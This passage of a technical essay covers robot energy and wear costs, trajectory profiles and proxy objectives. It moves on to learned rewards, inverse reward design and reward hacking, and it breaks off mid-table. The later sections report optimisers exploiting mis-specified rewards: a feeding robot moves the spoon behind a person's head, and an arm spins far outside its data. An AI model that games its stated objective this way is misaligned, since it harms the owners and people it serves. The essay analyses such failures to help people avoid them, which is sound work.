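The constants *a* and *b* depend on the material. Miner's rule then adds up the fractions of life used at each stress, as Palmgren did for bearings. *Prolonging Tool Life* uses both laws to calculate its reward. A simulation divides the robot's tool into small elements, breaks each element's stress history into cycles and adds up the damage. The most damaged element sets the life of the whole tool. Torque can be a poor stand-in for wear partly because a grip or contact point that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a thin part of the tool.

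For surfaces that slide, engineers use a law that John Archard published in 1953:

$$Q = \frac{K W s}{H}$$

*Q* is the volume of material lost, *W* is the force pressing the surfaces together, *s* is the distance they slide and *H* is the hardness of the softer surface. The constant *K* comes from experiments and is around 10⁻⁸ for mild wear and 10⁻² for severe wear. Theodor Reye had reached the same conclusion in 1860, when he proposed that the volume lost is proportional to the work done by friction. So in sliding, reducing the energy lost to friction also reduces wear. If the constants stay the same, a robot that halves the friction losses under a dragged crate also halves the scratching.

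Battery wear follows no equally simple law. Batteries age faster with deep discharges and with high currents, partly because high currents heat the cells. A motion that draws its energy in a short burst therefore wears the battery more than one that draws the same energy evenly.

Halving the load has very different effects on these losses:

| Loss | Grows with | Half the load divides it by |
|---|---|---|
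| Sliding wear | load | 2 |
| Motor heating | torque squared | 4 |
| Ball-bearing damage | load cubed | 8 |
| Fatigue, if *b* = 5 | fifth power of stress | 32 |

Most objectives for walking robots penalize squared torque, which matches how motor heating grows with torque. This penalty gives peak loads too little weight for limiting fatigue and too much for limiting sliding wear.

### Three ways to make the same move

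Consider a joint that turns a load in a horizontal plane, without friction, so that torque does nothing except speed the load up and slow it down. The joint has to turn through a fixed angle in a fixed time, starting and ending at rest. In units where the inertia, the angle and the time are all 1, torque equals acceleration, *a*. The heating is then

$$\int_0^1 a^2\,dt$$

times a constant of the motor. If the load on the bearing is proportional to torque, the damage to the bearing is proportional to

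$$\int_0^1 |a|^3\,v\,dt$$

where *v* is the speed. Multiplying by the speed turns a sum over time into a sum over distance.

The crudest motion accelerates at full torque for half the time and brakes at full torque for the other half. To cover half the distance in half the time from rest, it needs an acceleration of 4, because ½ × 4 × (½)² = ½. The heating is 4² = 16. The torque has a magnitude of 4 over the whole distance, so the bearing damage is 4³ = 64.

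The motion that heats the motor least has an acceleration that falls in a straight line:

$$a = 6 - 12t, \qquad v = 6t(1-t)$$

The proof is short. Suppose some other motion meets the same conditions and has acceleration *a* + *d*. Its heating is

$$\int a^2\,dt + 2\int a\,d\,dt + \int d^2\,dt$$

Both motions end at the same speed and position, so *d* and *t* × *d* both integrate to zero. Since *a* is a straight line in *t*, the middle term also integrates to zero. The last term is positive unless the two motions are identical, so every other motion heats the motor more. For the straight-line acceleration, the heating integral is 12 and the bearing-damage integral is 27.

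The minimum-jerk motion minimises the integral of squared jerk instead. It also has to start and end with zero torque, because a sudden jump in torque means infinite jerk. The same kind of proof, applied to jerk, shows that the position must be a fifth-degree polynomial in time, and the position, speed and acceleration at each end fix its six coefficients:

$$q = 10t^3 - 15t^4 + 6t^5$$

$$v = 30t^2(1-t)^2, \qquad a = 60t(1-t)(1-2t)$$

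Its heating is 120/7, or about 17.1, and its bearing damage is about 75. The table also lists the peak torque and the highest mechanical power the motor has to deliver, which matters for the battery.

| Motion | Heating | Peak torque | Peak power | Bearing damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration, full braking | 16 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Least heating | 12 | 6 | 3.5 | 27 |
| Minimum jerk | 17.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 75 |

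The smoothest of the three motions causes the most heating and bearing damage. It heats the motor 43% more than the least-heating motion does, and damages the bearing 2.8 times as much. Because it starts and stops so gently, it has to move faster in the middle, reaching a speed of 1.9 compared with 1.5 for the least-heating motion. Its torque also peaks about a fifth of the way through, when the joint is already turning fast, so the bearing makes many revolutions under a heavy load. The least-heating motion has a slightly higher peak torque, but only at the very start and end, when the joint is hardly turning.

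With a bearing exponent of 4, the three damage figures become 256, 111 and 381. Their order stays the same, and minimum jerk compares even less favorably with the other two.

The motions rank differently for fatigue in a gear or shaft, which depends mostly on the peak load, so no motion is best for every part of the machine. Each move loads the part once in each direction. If the machine is perfectly rigid and damage grows with the fifth power of the peak load, the least-heating motion does 7.6 times as much fatigue damage as the crude one, and minimum jerk does 6.3 times as much.

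A common compromise in industry is to accelerate steadily for a third of the time, cruise for a third and brake for a third. Its heating (13.5) and peak torque (4.5) are each about 13% above the lowest in the table. Its bearing damage (46) is about 70% higher than that of the least-heating motion, but lower than that of the other two. That balance may partly explain its popularity. *Task Specific Trajectory Profile Selection for Energy Efficient Servo Drive Movements* (Hansen, Eggers and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports distinct energy savings from choosing the profile and duration well.

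The choice of profile matters less for an arm that mostly holds up a weight. A constant torque *g* against gravity adds *g*² to the heating of every motion in the table. If *g* is 10, the three figures become 116, 112 and 117, and the least-heating motion saves only about 4%.

### What minimum jerk does buy

These figures assume a rigid machine that follows its commands perfectly. Melchiorri, in *Trajectory Planning*, warns that sudden changes in acceleration can strain a mechanism and make it vibrate. Belts, shafts and gearboxes are slightly springy, and when the torque on a spring with little damping jumps, the spring overshoots by nearly the size of the jump. In the least-heating motion, the torque jumps from 0 to 6 at the start, so the torque in the shaft briefly approaches 12. In the crude motion, it flips from 4 to −4 halfway through and can swing to almost −12. Minimum jerk has no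 jumps, so if the machine vibrates much faster than the move itself, the torque in the shaft stays close to its planned peak of 5.8, about half as high as in the other two. With an exponent of 5, that means very roughly a thirtieth of the fatigue damage. Minimum jerk is therefore the best for the shaft on a springy machine, although it is nearly the worst on a rigid one.

Vibration also causes delay, because an arm that is still shaking when it arrives has to wait before it can grip or weld. To leave time for that wait, it has to move faster, which heats the motor more. Heating is proportional to 1/*T*³, where *T* is the duration of the motion, so a least-heating motion completed in 89% of the available time heats the motor as much as a minimum-jerk motion that uses all of it. If the shaking takes more than 11% of the available time to die down, minimum jerk is better even for heating.

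Its effect on backlash, the play between gear teeth, is more mixed. When the torque changes direction, the teeth cross the gap and strike the other side. In the crude motion, they cross it under full braking torque. In the other two, the torque passes through zero gradually, so the teeth meet more gently. The least-heating motion is gentler than minimum jerk at this point, because its torque changes at a rate of 12 rather than 30. Minimum jerk is gentler at the start of the move, where it takes up any slack with a small torque, while the least-heating motion suddenly applies a torque of 6.

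A designer can get most of these benefits without going all the way to minimum jerk. Suppose the torque rises steadily from zero over a short fraction ε of the move, then falls in a straight line as before, with the same ramp in reverse at the end. The heating is then

$$\frac{12}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

With ramps of 5%, the heating is 13.3, the peak torque is 6.3, and the bearing damage is 36, which is less than half the bearing damage of minimum jerk. In a one-second move, each ramp lasts 50 milliseconds, long enough to suppress most vibration at 20 hertz and above. A machine that vibrates more slowly needs longer ramps. Melchiorri recommends a related shape, the "double S", which limits how fast acceleration changes. Adding a small penalty on squared jerk to a penalty on squared torque also produces roughly this kind of motion, while a large jerk penalty pushes the motion towards minimum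 jerk.

Jerk measurements have to include the start and end of the move, where the acceleration of the least-heating motion jumps. Between those jumps, its jerk is a constant −12, so its integral of squared jerk is 144, compared with 720 for the minimum-jerk motion. A simulation that leaves out the jumps will therefore make the least-heating motion look smoother than the minimum-jerk motion.

### How long the move should take

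So far all the motions have taken the same time. In practice, robots that move smoothly often also move slowly, and slowness has a much larger effect. According to Melchiorri, making a motion take λ times as long reduces its speeds by a factor of λ and its accelerations by a factor of λ². For a pure inertia, torque also falls by a factor of λ². The heat per second falls by a factor of λ⁴ but continues for λ times as long, so the total heat falls by a factor of λ³. The joint turns through the same angle, so bearing damage falls by the cube of λ², or λ⁶. Taking twice as long therefore cuts heating to an eighth and bearing damage to a sixty-fourth.

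These effects easily outweigh the differences between profiles. A minimum-jerk motion that takes 19% longer than the motion that heats the motor least for a given duration does the same damage to the bearing and heats the motor less. Anyone who compares a smooth policy with a jerky one without holding the duration fixed may therefore attribute savings to smoothness when they come from moving more slowly. This could be true of the large energy saving in Liu and colleagues' simulated plans, which were compared with the fastest motion.

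Slowness has a cost as well, because the electronics draw power for as long as the robot is on. With invented but plausible numbers, the energy of a move in joules might be

$$E = 40T + \frac{160}{T^3}$$

where the first term is 40 watts of overhead and the second is motor heating. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$40 - \frac{480}{T^4} = 0$$

so *T*⁴ = 12 and *T* is 1.86 seconds. At that point the overhead uses exactly three times as much energy as the heating.

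| Duration | Energy until the move ends | Energy over a fixed 3-second cycle | Bearing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 200 J | 280 J | 100% |
| 1.5 s | 107 J | 167 J | 8.8% |
| 1.86 s | 99 J | 145 J | 2.4% |
| 2 s | 100 J | 140 J | 1.6% |
| 3 s | 126 J | 126 J | 0.14% |

The energy in the second column is lowest for a move lasting 1.86 seconds. Slowing a faster move to that duration saves both energy and wear. Slowing it further uses more energy but continues to reduce bearing damage. Going from 1.86 to 2 seconds takes less than 1 extra joule and cuts the damage by about a third. Going on to 3 seconds takes another 26 joules and removes most of the remaining damage.

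The third column describes a robot that has to wait for the rest of a three-second cycle. It draws 40 watts of overhead whether it is moving or waiting, so moving slowly adds nothing to the overhead. The move therefore uses the least energy when it takes the full three seconds, and saving energy no longer conflicts with reducing wear. The two conflict only if finishing early lets the robot switch off or start another job.

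Petrichenko and colleagues found that the Franka arm used less energy when it moved faster, because overhead accounts for about 95% of its power during a move. They counted energy only until each move ended. In car factories, by contrast, robots typically move at full speed and then stand idle. In *Energy Optimization of Robotic Cells*, Bukata, Šůcha and colleagues (2017) estimate that changing the robots' speeds alone could save up to 17.6% of the energy in a cell at the carmaker Škoda, with the production rate held fixed.

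Bukata and colleagues describe the energy of a move as the sum of a constant and terms in *T*, 1/*T*, 1/*T*² and 1/*T*³. The simple model keeps only the *T* and 1/*T*³ terms, but each of the others has a natural physical interpretation. Steady friction uses the same energy however long the move takes. Friction that rises with speed, as in thick grease, takes energy in proportion to 1/*T*. The 1/*T*² term fits the energy of motion, which a drive without storage loses as heat whenever it brakes. Holding up a weight adds to the *T* term, because the arm's motors heat up for as long as they hold it. The duration that uses the least energy is therefore shorter for such an arm than for one with the same inertia and electronics that moves in a horizontal plane.

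Bearing damage doesn't keep falling as 1/*T*⁶ either, because the load can't drop below the weight the bearing supports. On most arms, the damage therefore levels off. Zaretsky also points out that bearing life depends on the oil film between the surfaces, which gets thinner as the bearing turns more slowly. A very slow joint may lose the film altogether.

Engineers also disagree about whether steel has a fatigue limit, a stress below which it never fails. If it does, slowing down further once the stress is below that limit does not extend bearing life. ISO 281, an international standard for bearing life, allows for such a limit, which would make the predicted life close to infinite under most ordinary conditions. Zaretsky rejects this as unrealistic and warns that it would lead designers to choose bearings that are too small.

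Slowing down also does little to reduce sliding wear under a constant weight. In Archard's law, wear depends on force and distance but not on speed, so dragging a crate slowly scratches the floor about as much as dragging it quickly.

### Brakes, cutting tools and tyres

In other decisions, saving energy adds to wear directly, or saving one surface wears out another.

A robot can hold its raised arm still with its motors, which use power, or with its brakes, which don't. Bukata and colleagues note that frequent braking can save a significant amount of energy, but the brakes last only about 5 million cycles and factories expect a robot to last about 15 years. For the brakes to last that long, a robot running day and night can apply them at most once every 95 seconds on average. Applying them once a minute would wear them out in nine and a half years. The designer has to compare the energy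 saved at each stop with one five-millionth of the cost of new brakes, and short stops may not save enough to justify the wear.

#### Cutting tools

Frederick Taylor, better known for his theory of management, spent years studying how fast lathes should cut metal. The law that he published in 1907 relates the cutting speed *V* to the life *L* of the cutting edge:

$$V L^n = C$$

The constants *n* and *C* depend on the materials. With *n* = 0.25, a typical value for carbide inserts, life falls with the fourth power of speed. Cutting 20% faster divides it by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so the edge lasts less than half as long. Each part takes 17% less cutting time, so the machine's fixed energy use per part falls by the same proportion. The shorter cutting time also limits the rise in insert use per part to 73%, rather than the 107% that shorter edge life alone would cause.

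Suppose that a part takes 5 minutes to cut, a €4 edge lasts 60 minutes and the machine draws a steady 2 kW at €0.25 per kWh. Cutting 20% faster saves 0.7 cents of electricity per part but adds 24 cents in inserts. It also saves 50 seconds per part, which is worth 83 cents if an hour of machine time is worth €60, so the faster speed easily justifies the extra inserts. If electricity and inserts were the only costs, the machine should instead cut at less than half its present speed.

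The formula behind this has the same form as the duration model. If *t* is the cutting time per part, the cost of machine time is proportional to *t* and the cost of inserts to 1/*t*³. At the cheapest speed, machine time again costs three times as much as inserts. If we ignore electricity and the time spent changing the edge, that speed in this example is about 50% faster than the present one, with the edge replaced every 12 minutes. A machine with more expensive inserts, or with no other work waiting, should cut more slowly.

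#### Tyres and floors

The hardness in Archard's law is that of the softer surface. If a hard plastic wheel rolls and slips over a varnished floor, the varnish is usually softer and gets most of the wear. A soft rubber tyre moves that wear from the floor to the robot, and probably increases energy use too, because soft rubber loses more energy as it flexes.

Replacing a hard wheel with a soft tyre can increase the total volume of worn material, since a softer material loses more volume for the same force and distance. But the choice should depend on the cost of repair. If the hard wheel does 3 cents of damage to the floor and 0.2 cents to itself on each pass, while the soft tyre does 0.8 cents to the floor and 1 cent to itself, the soft tyre is cheaper, at 1.8 cents per pass instead of 3.2. As with the crate, an operator who doesn't pay for the floor will prefer the hard wheel, even though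 it damages the floor more.

Hardness is only a rough guide to whether the tyre or the floor will wear more. Rubber also wears by tearing, and a soft tyre can pick up grit and hold it against the floor like sandpaper. On a dusty floor, a softer tyre might both wear out faster and leave more scratches.

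## Misjudging costs that move together

Slowing down a fast robot arm saves energy and reduces bearing wear. A simulator can estimate energy use but seldom bearing wear, so a designer may penalise energy use and assume that this will protect the bearings too. Sometimes that assumption is sound, but at other times it leads the designer to penalise the same wear twice, or to penalise something that cannot produce the right behaviour however large the penalty.

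### When one measurement can serve for two costs

An owner who wants to keep both energy use and wear low can use energy as a stand-in for wear if, of any two available motions, the one that uses less energy also does less damage. A high correlation does not guarantee this. Over the five durations in the table for the duration model, the energy used until the move ends and the bearing damage have a correlation of 0.96, mostly because the one-second move is by far the worst on both. But the three-second move does the least damage and uses the second most energy. Energy and damage rank moves of up to 1.86 seconds in the same order, so energy is a safe stand-in for a robot that never has time to move more slowly than that.

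The plans that Liu and colleagues computed for their façade arm show a similar split. The least-jerk plan took 18.9 seconds and the least-energy plan took 23.3.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on choosing between options with several aims, lets a team drop a criterion on which all its options score alike, but advises caution because later options may differ on it. Training a policy makes such differences more likely, since it finds motions that the designer never considered. If the robot lifts the crate in every test the designer runs, floor damage is always zero and the term for it looks unnecessary, but the term matters once the robot starts dragging the crate.

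Even when two costs rank a robot's options in the same order, substituting one for the other can mislead the robot if it also has to weigh a third cost, such as delay. For a joint that only moves a mass, motor heating falls with the cube of the move's duration and bearing damage with the sixth power, so both rank all durations in the same order. Suppose a one-second move does 0.64 cents of damage and each second of delay costs 0.03 cents. The cheapest move then takes 2 seconds and costs 0.07 cents in total. If the designer uses heat in place of damage, priced so that the two are equal for a one-second move, the robot takes 2.83 seconds and the true cost is 0.086 cents. The robot moves too slowly because heat falls more gradually than damage, so slowing down still appears to save money after most of the damage has been avoided. Squaring the heat before pricing it corrects this, because the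 square of 1/*T*³ is 1/*T*⁶.

### Paying for the same wear twice

A designer who has a good estimate of wear may also add a smoothness penalty as a precaution. Whether this is a mistake depends on why smoothness matters. In their classic 1976 text on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa distinguished ends, which people want for their own sake, from means, which people want for their results. Asking why something matters, and then why the answer matters, usually shows which it is. Low jerk matters because jerky motion shakes the gears and can waste energy. Worn gears matter because the owner has to buy new ones, and the questions can stop there. Smoothness is a means to low wear and low energy use, so adding a smoothness penalty to an objective that already includes both doesn't improve it.

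Suppose a robot can make a delivery fast or slowly, at these costs in cents:

| | Energy | Wear | Delay | Total | Smoothness penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Slow | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |

The smoothness penalty counts the wear a second time, so a fast delivery incurs 6 cents in penalties for 3 cents' worth of wear. The robot therefore goes slowly, and each delivery costs 1.5 cents more than it needs to. The same thing happens whenever the penalty double-counts more than three-quarters of the wear.

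*Multi-criteria analysis* illustrates a good test for double counting with a drug company. Two compounds cost the same to develop and will earn the same, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need apart from the money. The same test for a robot compares two motions with equal energy use, wear and delay, one smoother than the other. Most warehouse owners would presumably not care which the robot used. But if the robot carries soup, or works beside people whom sudden movements frighten, the owner will prefer the smoother motion. Smoothness then deserves its own term, weighted by the harm from spills or fright rather than by gear wear.

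Energy and wear also often move together, but counting both is not double counting, because the owner pays for both electricity and repairs. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, suggest using correlations to find objectives that may overlap, particularly when there are many. A high correlation between two costs is a good reason to run the test on them, but it can't show whether one is superfluous.

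People also tend to give overlapping and indirect measures too much weight. Marttunen and colleagues cite studies in which splitting an objective into parts could raise its weight even though the parts added no new information. A reward with separate penalties for jerk, acceleration, torque and change of command may therefore penalize wear more than its designer would have chosen to with a single penalty for wear. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, asked people to assess pollution controls twice, once by their cost and the resulting illness, and once by their cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes, and the bias was large. The best-fitting explanation was that people relied on how important each aim seemed in general instead of working out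 how much of one they would give up for the other. Although the study did not involve robot design, a designer who gives jerk a large weight because wear is important is reasoning in the same way.

### Why tuning the weights is not a cure

Designers often adjust weights until the robot behaves well, which corrects its choice on a single task but can leave some double counting that causes mistakes on others. If the smoothness penalty in the delivery example keeps half its weight, the totals are 8.5 for fast and 9 for slow, and the robot goes fast again. But the objective still counts wear one and a half times. On a route where going slowly costs 5 cents of delay instead of 6, fast is still cheaper, at 7 cents against 7.5. With the extra wear counted, the totals are 8.5 for fast and 8 for slow, so the robot goes slowly.

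A more careful designer might halve both the wear term and the smoothness penalty. On deliveries the two are equal, so this restores the true totals exactly. They need not stay equal when the load changes. Suppose the robot has to move a heavy casting. It can carry it in one sweep with its arm outstretched, which is smooth but strains the elbow, or set it down halfway and take a better grip, which adds jerk but lowers the load:

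| | Energy | Wear | Delay | Total | Smoothness penalty | Total with both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Stop halfway | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 3 | 9 |

The tuned robot chooses the sweep and wastes 1.5 cents. Its weights are based on a given amount of jerk always going with the same amount of wear, which was true for deliveries but is false for castings. The reliable fix is to delete the smoothness penalty and count the full cost of wear, which gives the right choice in all of these cases.

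A designer who has no estimate of wear can't do that. With only the smoothness penalty, the robot chooses the sweep however heavily that penalty is weighted, because the sweep is better on every term in the objective.

### A price on energy that can never be high enough

The duration model has the same defect. A move that takes *T* seconds uses 40*T* + 160/*T*³ joules, which is lowest at 1.86 seconds, where *T*⁴ = 12. If the objective charges *p* for each joule and *c* for each second of delay, the best duration satisfies

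$$T^4 = \frac{12}{1 + c/(40p)}$$

As *p* rises, the fraction *c*/(40*p*) shrinks towards zero and *T* approaches 1.86 seconds from below. Even multiplying the price of energy by a thousand cannot raise *T* above 1.86 seconds, because moves slower than that use more energy.

Wear can easily justify slowing the robot more than any price on energy would. Suppose a one-second move does 1 cent of damage to the bearings, electricity costs €0.25 per kWh and the robot has so little other work that a second of delay costs only 0.01 cents. The cheapest duration is then about 2.5 seconds, at 0.030 cents. Raising the price on energy can slow the move only to 1.86 seconds, at 0.043 cents, which is about 45% more. If energy were measured over a fixed three-second cycle, including the waiting, a high price could slow the move to three seconds, so the period over which energy is measured may matter more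 than its price.

Jerk keeps falling as a move gets slower, so a jerk penalty has no such ceiling. But when the duration is fixed, a heavier penalty pushes the motion towards the minimum-jerk profile, which is hard on the bearings of a rigid machine.

### Torque for power, jerk for wear

Published objectives use both kinds of stand-in, some with better reasons than others. In *Functional Co-Optimization Of Articulated Robots*, Spielberg, Araki and colleagues (2017) optimised the bodies and movements of simulated robots together, including a six-legged robot that had to reach a button 15 centimetres above the ground. The researchers wanted small motors, so they minimised the highest power that any motor would need. They used the highest torque as the measure because the electrical power of the motors they considered is, they said, proportional to torque. If so, the two measures rank all motions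 in the same order and the shortcut is sound.

Peak torque can't be used to estimate peak mechanical power, because the three ways to make the same move compared earlier rank in opposite orders on the two measures. It can't be used to estimate battery charge either, since the motion with the lowest peak torque heats the motor a third more than necessary.

Liu and colleagues have a weaker case for using jerk as a stand-in for joint wear. Hydraulic cylinders drive their arm's joints. The seals in these cylinders slide, so by Archard's law seal wear depends on force and distance, not on jerk. Gentler motion may still protect the seals from pressure spikes, but someone would have to test that.

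Their energy measure is a root-mean-square of torque times speed, a kind of average power over the move, so a longer move can lower it even if the total energy stays the same. Multiplying by the duration roughly corrects for this. The 76% drop between the fastest plan and the one with the least jerk becomes 57%, and the further 42% drop to the plan with the least energy becomes 28%. These figures still exclude the energy used by the hydraulic pump and electronics while the arm is moving.

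### When the data cannot separate the weights

A designer can have a program estimate the weights instead of choosing them by hand. The program can use demonstrations, searching for weights that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice, or preferences, where people say which of two motions is better. Neither method can separate costs that always moved together in the data.

The usual model of preferences, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers motion *B* to motion *A* as

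$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r* is the total reward of a motion. Let the reward be minus the weighted costs, with *E* for energy and *W* for wear:

$$r = -(w_E E + w_W W)$$

If *W* was exactly 2*E* in every motion that people compared, this becomes

$$r = -(w_E + 2w_W)\,E$$

The comparisons can therefore determine the sum *w*_E + 2*w*_W but not the individual weights. If the sum is 3, the weights might be 3 for energy and 0 for wear, or 1 and 1, or even −1 and 2. All three pairs fit the data equally well and would score equally well in a test on new motions of the same kind. No number of further comparisons of that kind would distinguish them.

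These weights give different results once the robot finds a motion that saves 2 units of wear for 1 extra unit of energy, as some slower moves do. With weights of 3 on energy and 0 on wear, this motion raises the total cost by 3. With 1 and 1, it lowers the cost by 1. With −1 and 2, it lowers the cost by 5, and wasting energy would lower the cost even if it saved no wear. The weights the program settles on may depend on accidents such as its starting values.

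Real costs rarely move together perfectly, so the data usually contain some information about each weight, but it may be very little. In ordinary linear regression, if two costs have a correlation of 0.96, it takes about 13 times as many observations to estimate each weight as precisely as if the costs were uncorrelated. Demonstrations don't avoid this problem, because an experienced operator who always moves an arm slowly may be protecting the gearbox or the floor, or may just not be in a hurry.

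### A study of misidentified rewards

Learned rewards can fail in this way even when the correlations are weak. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated tasks with a known true reward, so they could check what a program had learned. In the main experiment, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and an assistive robot had to spoon-feed a person or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

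For each task they trained an expert policy, then replaced varying proportions of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 trials of very different quality. They used the true reward to label the better trial in each pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy for a million steps to maximise that learned reward.

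| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success when trained on it | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The unsuccessful policies scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did, 45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task, so the problem was not a failure to maximise it. The feeding robot had learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the trials the spoon approached from the front, where reducing that distance was the same as getting closer to the mouth. But moving the spoon behind the person's head reduced the signed distance further, and so scored even higher.

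The true reward for reaching includes a penalty on squared torque, but the learned reward penalised torque in one joint and rewarded it in the other at nearly every step. It also gave a little credit for fast rotation, because speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the data. The arm folded up and spun at speeds far outside the data, where that small credit added up to a high score. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds, accuracy on unseen pairs rose only slightly, but the policy improved drastically. The data therefore contained some evidence against the mistake, but the original learned reward still contained it.

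Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 4% to 10% at reaching, and hardly raised it at scratching. A penalty for straying from the behaviour in the data made the results worse. Fifty rounds of collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's behaviour did not fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues call this attempt preliminary and still think better ways of collecting data may help.

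Scratching well involves contact, movement and limited force. Giving the network a direct signal that a scratch had occurred helped much more, and performance rose sharply. In another test, hiding the food from the network that learned the feeding reward reduced success from 97% to 4%, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. This suggests that, for learning running costs, measuring wear would help more than thousands of extra comparisons between motions described only by torque and speed.

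The networks were small, each result averages three training runs, and the preferences came from a formula rather than people, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers have continued to study the problem, though. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to a failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay to the right. Agents learned to run right instead of going for the coin, even though the reward was correct. An agent can therefore learn the wrong aim even with perfect weights, if its training never separated that aim from the right one.

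### Cases that pull the costs apart

The direct remedy is to include options on which the costs move in different directions. An owner could compare holding an arm up with its motors and holding it up with its brakes, which trades energy against wear on the brakes, or compare a 1.86-second move with a three-second one, which trades energy against wear on the bearings. To separate four weights in a weighted sum, the differences between the options have to point in four independent directions. In the example where *w*_E + 2*w*_W is 3, someone who would give up exactly one unit of energy to save one unit of wear must have weights of 1 and 1. More of the old comparisons could not have shown this, however many were added. Tien and colleagues also added comparisons, but took them from whatever the policy happened to do instead of choosing them to separate one cause from another.

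Tuning can provide the same information if the designer does it separately in several places. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, which need not work in the others, and a program infers which true weights could explain them all. Suppose good behaviour in one warehouse, where wear is always twice the energy, shows that *w*_E + 2*w*_W = 3. In another, where wear is half the energy, it shows that *w*_E + ½*w*_W = 1.5. Only weights of 1 and 1 satisfy both. A designer tuning a single set of weights to work everywhere would have had to find them by trial and error.

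### Keeping doubt about the weights

Sometimes the separating cases come up only after the robot is at work. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore propose that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true weights are *w*, the probability that the designer writes down the weights *w̃* is

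$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here *φ̃* lists the average amounts of everything the reward might count, such as energy and wear, when a robot follows *w̃* in the training environment. The number β is high if the designer is good at choosing *w̃*. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of *w* from *w̃*. If two sets of true weights rate all behaviour in training alike, the robot cannot tell from *w̃* which set is right, so it treats both as possible.

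Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. In one version, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava. The cautious robot knew that its designer could equally well have relied on the other sensor, and it went to the place that both sensors identified as the target. It chose the path that did best under the worst of the plausible weights:

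$$\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

where *ξ* is a path and *φ*(*ξ*) lists what it contains. Across the experiments this robot entered lava in fewer runs than the literal one, although both did worse when a classifier had already labelled the terrain. The rewards came from the experimenters, who picked some of them at random, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the method assumes.

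For running costs, take the robot whose training showed only that *w*_E + 2*w*_W = 3, and assume neither weight is negative. The weight on energy can then be anything from 0 to 3. A new motion that saves 1 unit of energy and half a unit of wear lowers the total cost by between 0.75 and 3, depending on the weights, so the robot can adopt it. A motion that saves 2 units of wear but uses 1 extra unit of energy could lower the total by as much as 3 or raise it by as much as 3, so the cautious robot doesn't adopt it. Planning with the average of the possible weights gives a change of exactly zero, which hides how large the gain or loss could be.

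Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that such caution would make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Its choices also depend on what counts as zero reward, because it judges the worst case against that baseline. For running costs, the robot's present behaviour is a natural baseline, but using it favours whatever the robot already does. A robot that has always moved in 1.86 seconds would never try 2.5, even if that lowered its running costs. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums, requiring only that the robot can carry out the Bayesian calculation at least approximately.

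*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats the stated reward as a guess. It models the true reward as unknown to the agent and assumes that, given the true reward, the stated one carries no information about the environment where the agent will act. A designer who chooses weights before knowing how energy and wear will be related on site is in much the same position.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be the key to using this kind of doubt well. The robot in the example could ask whether to spend 1 extra unit of energy to save 2 units of wear. A yes would rule out the half of the range where the weight on energy is above 1.5, and the robot could slow down.

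## How an optimiser exploits a cost that is missing or badly measured

A robot that treats the weights in its objective as certain has no reason to ask its owner about them, so it maximises the objective as it stands. If that objective omits a running cost or measures it badly, more training can make the robot's behaviour worse. Researchers call this reward hacking when a policy scores well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one. Theorists have found conditions under which this must happen, and others under which staying close to familiar behaviour prevents it.

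### A theorem about unnamed attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective names only some of them. More of each attribute is always better: more work done, more charge left in the battery, a floor in better condition. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Physical limits restrict which combinations are possible, and the model expresses them as

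$$C(s) \le 0$$

where *s* lists the attributes and *C* also rises with each of them. Improving anything therefore uses up part of a common budget. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot may change the world in any way the budget allows, as long as its objective eventually gets as high as it can.

If this process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest value. Suppose the objective omits the floor's condition, and the floor is not yet in its worst state. The robot could still raise the objective by letting the floor get slightly worse and spending the freed budget on something the objective includes, so the process has not settled.

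Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not even be a bad outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator who accepts *d* euros of floor damage a week can save 4√*d* euros elsewhere:

| Floor damage | Operator's savings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
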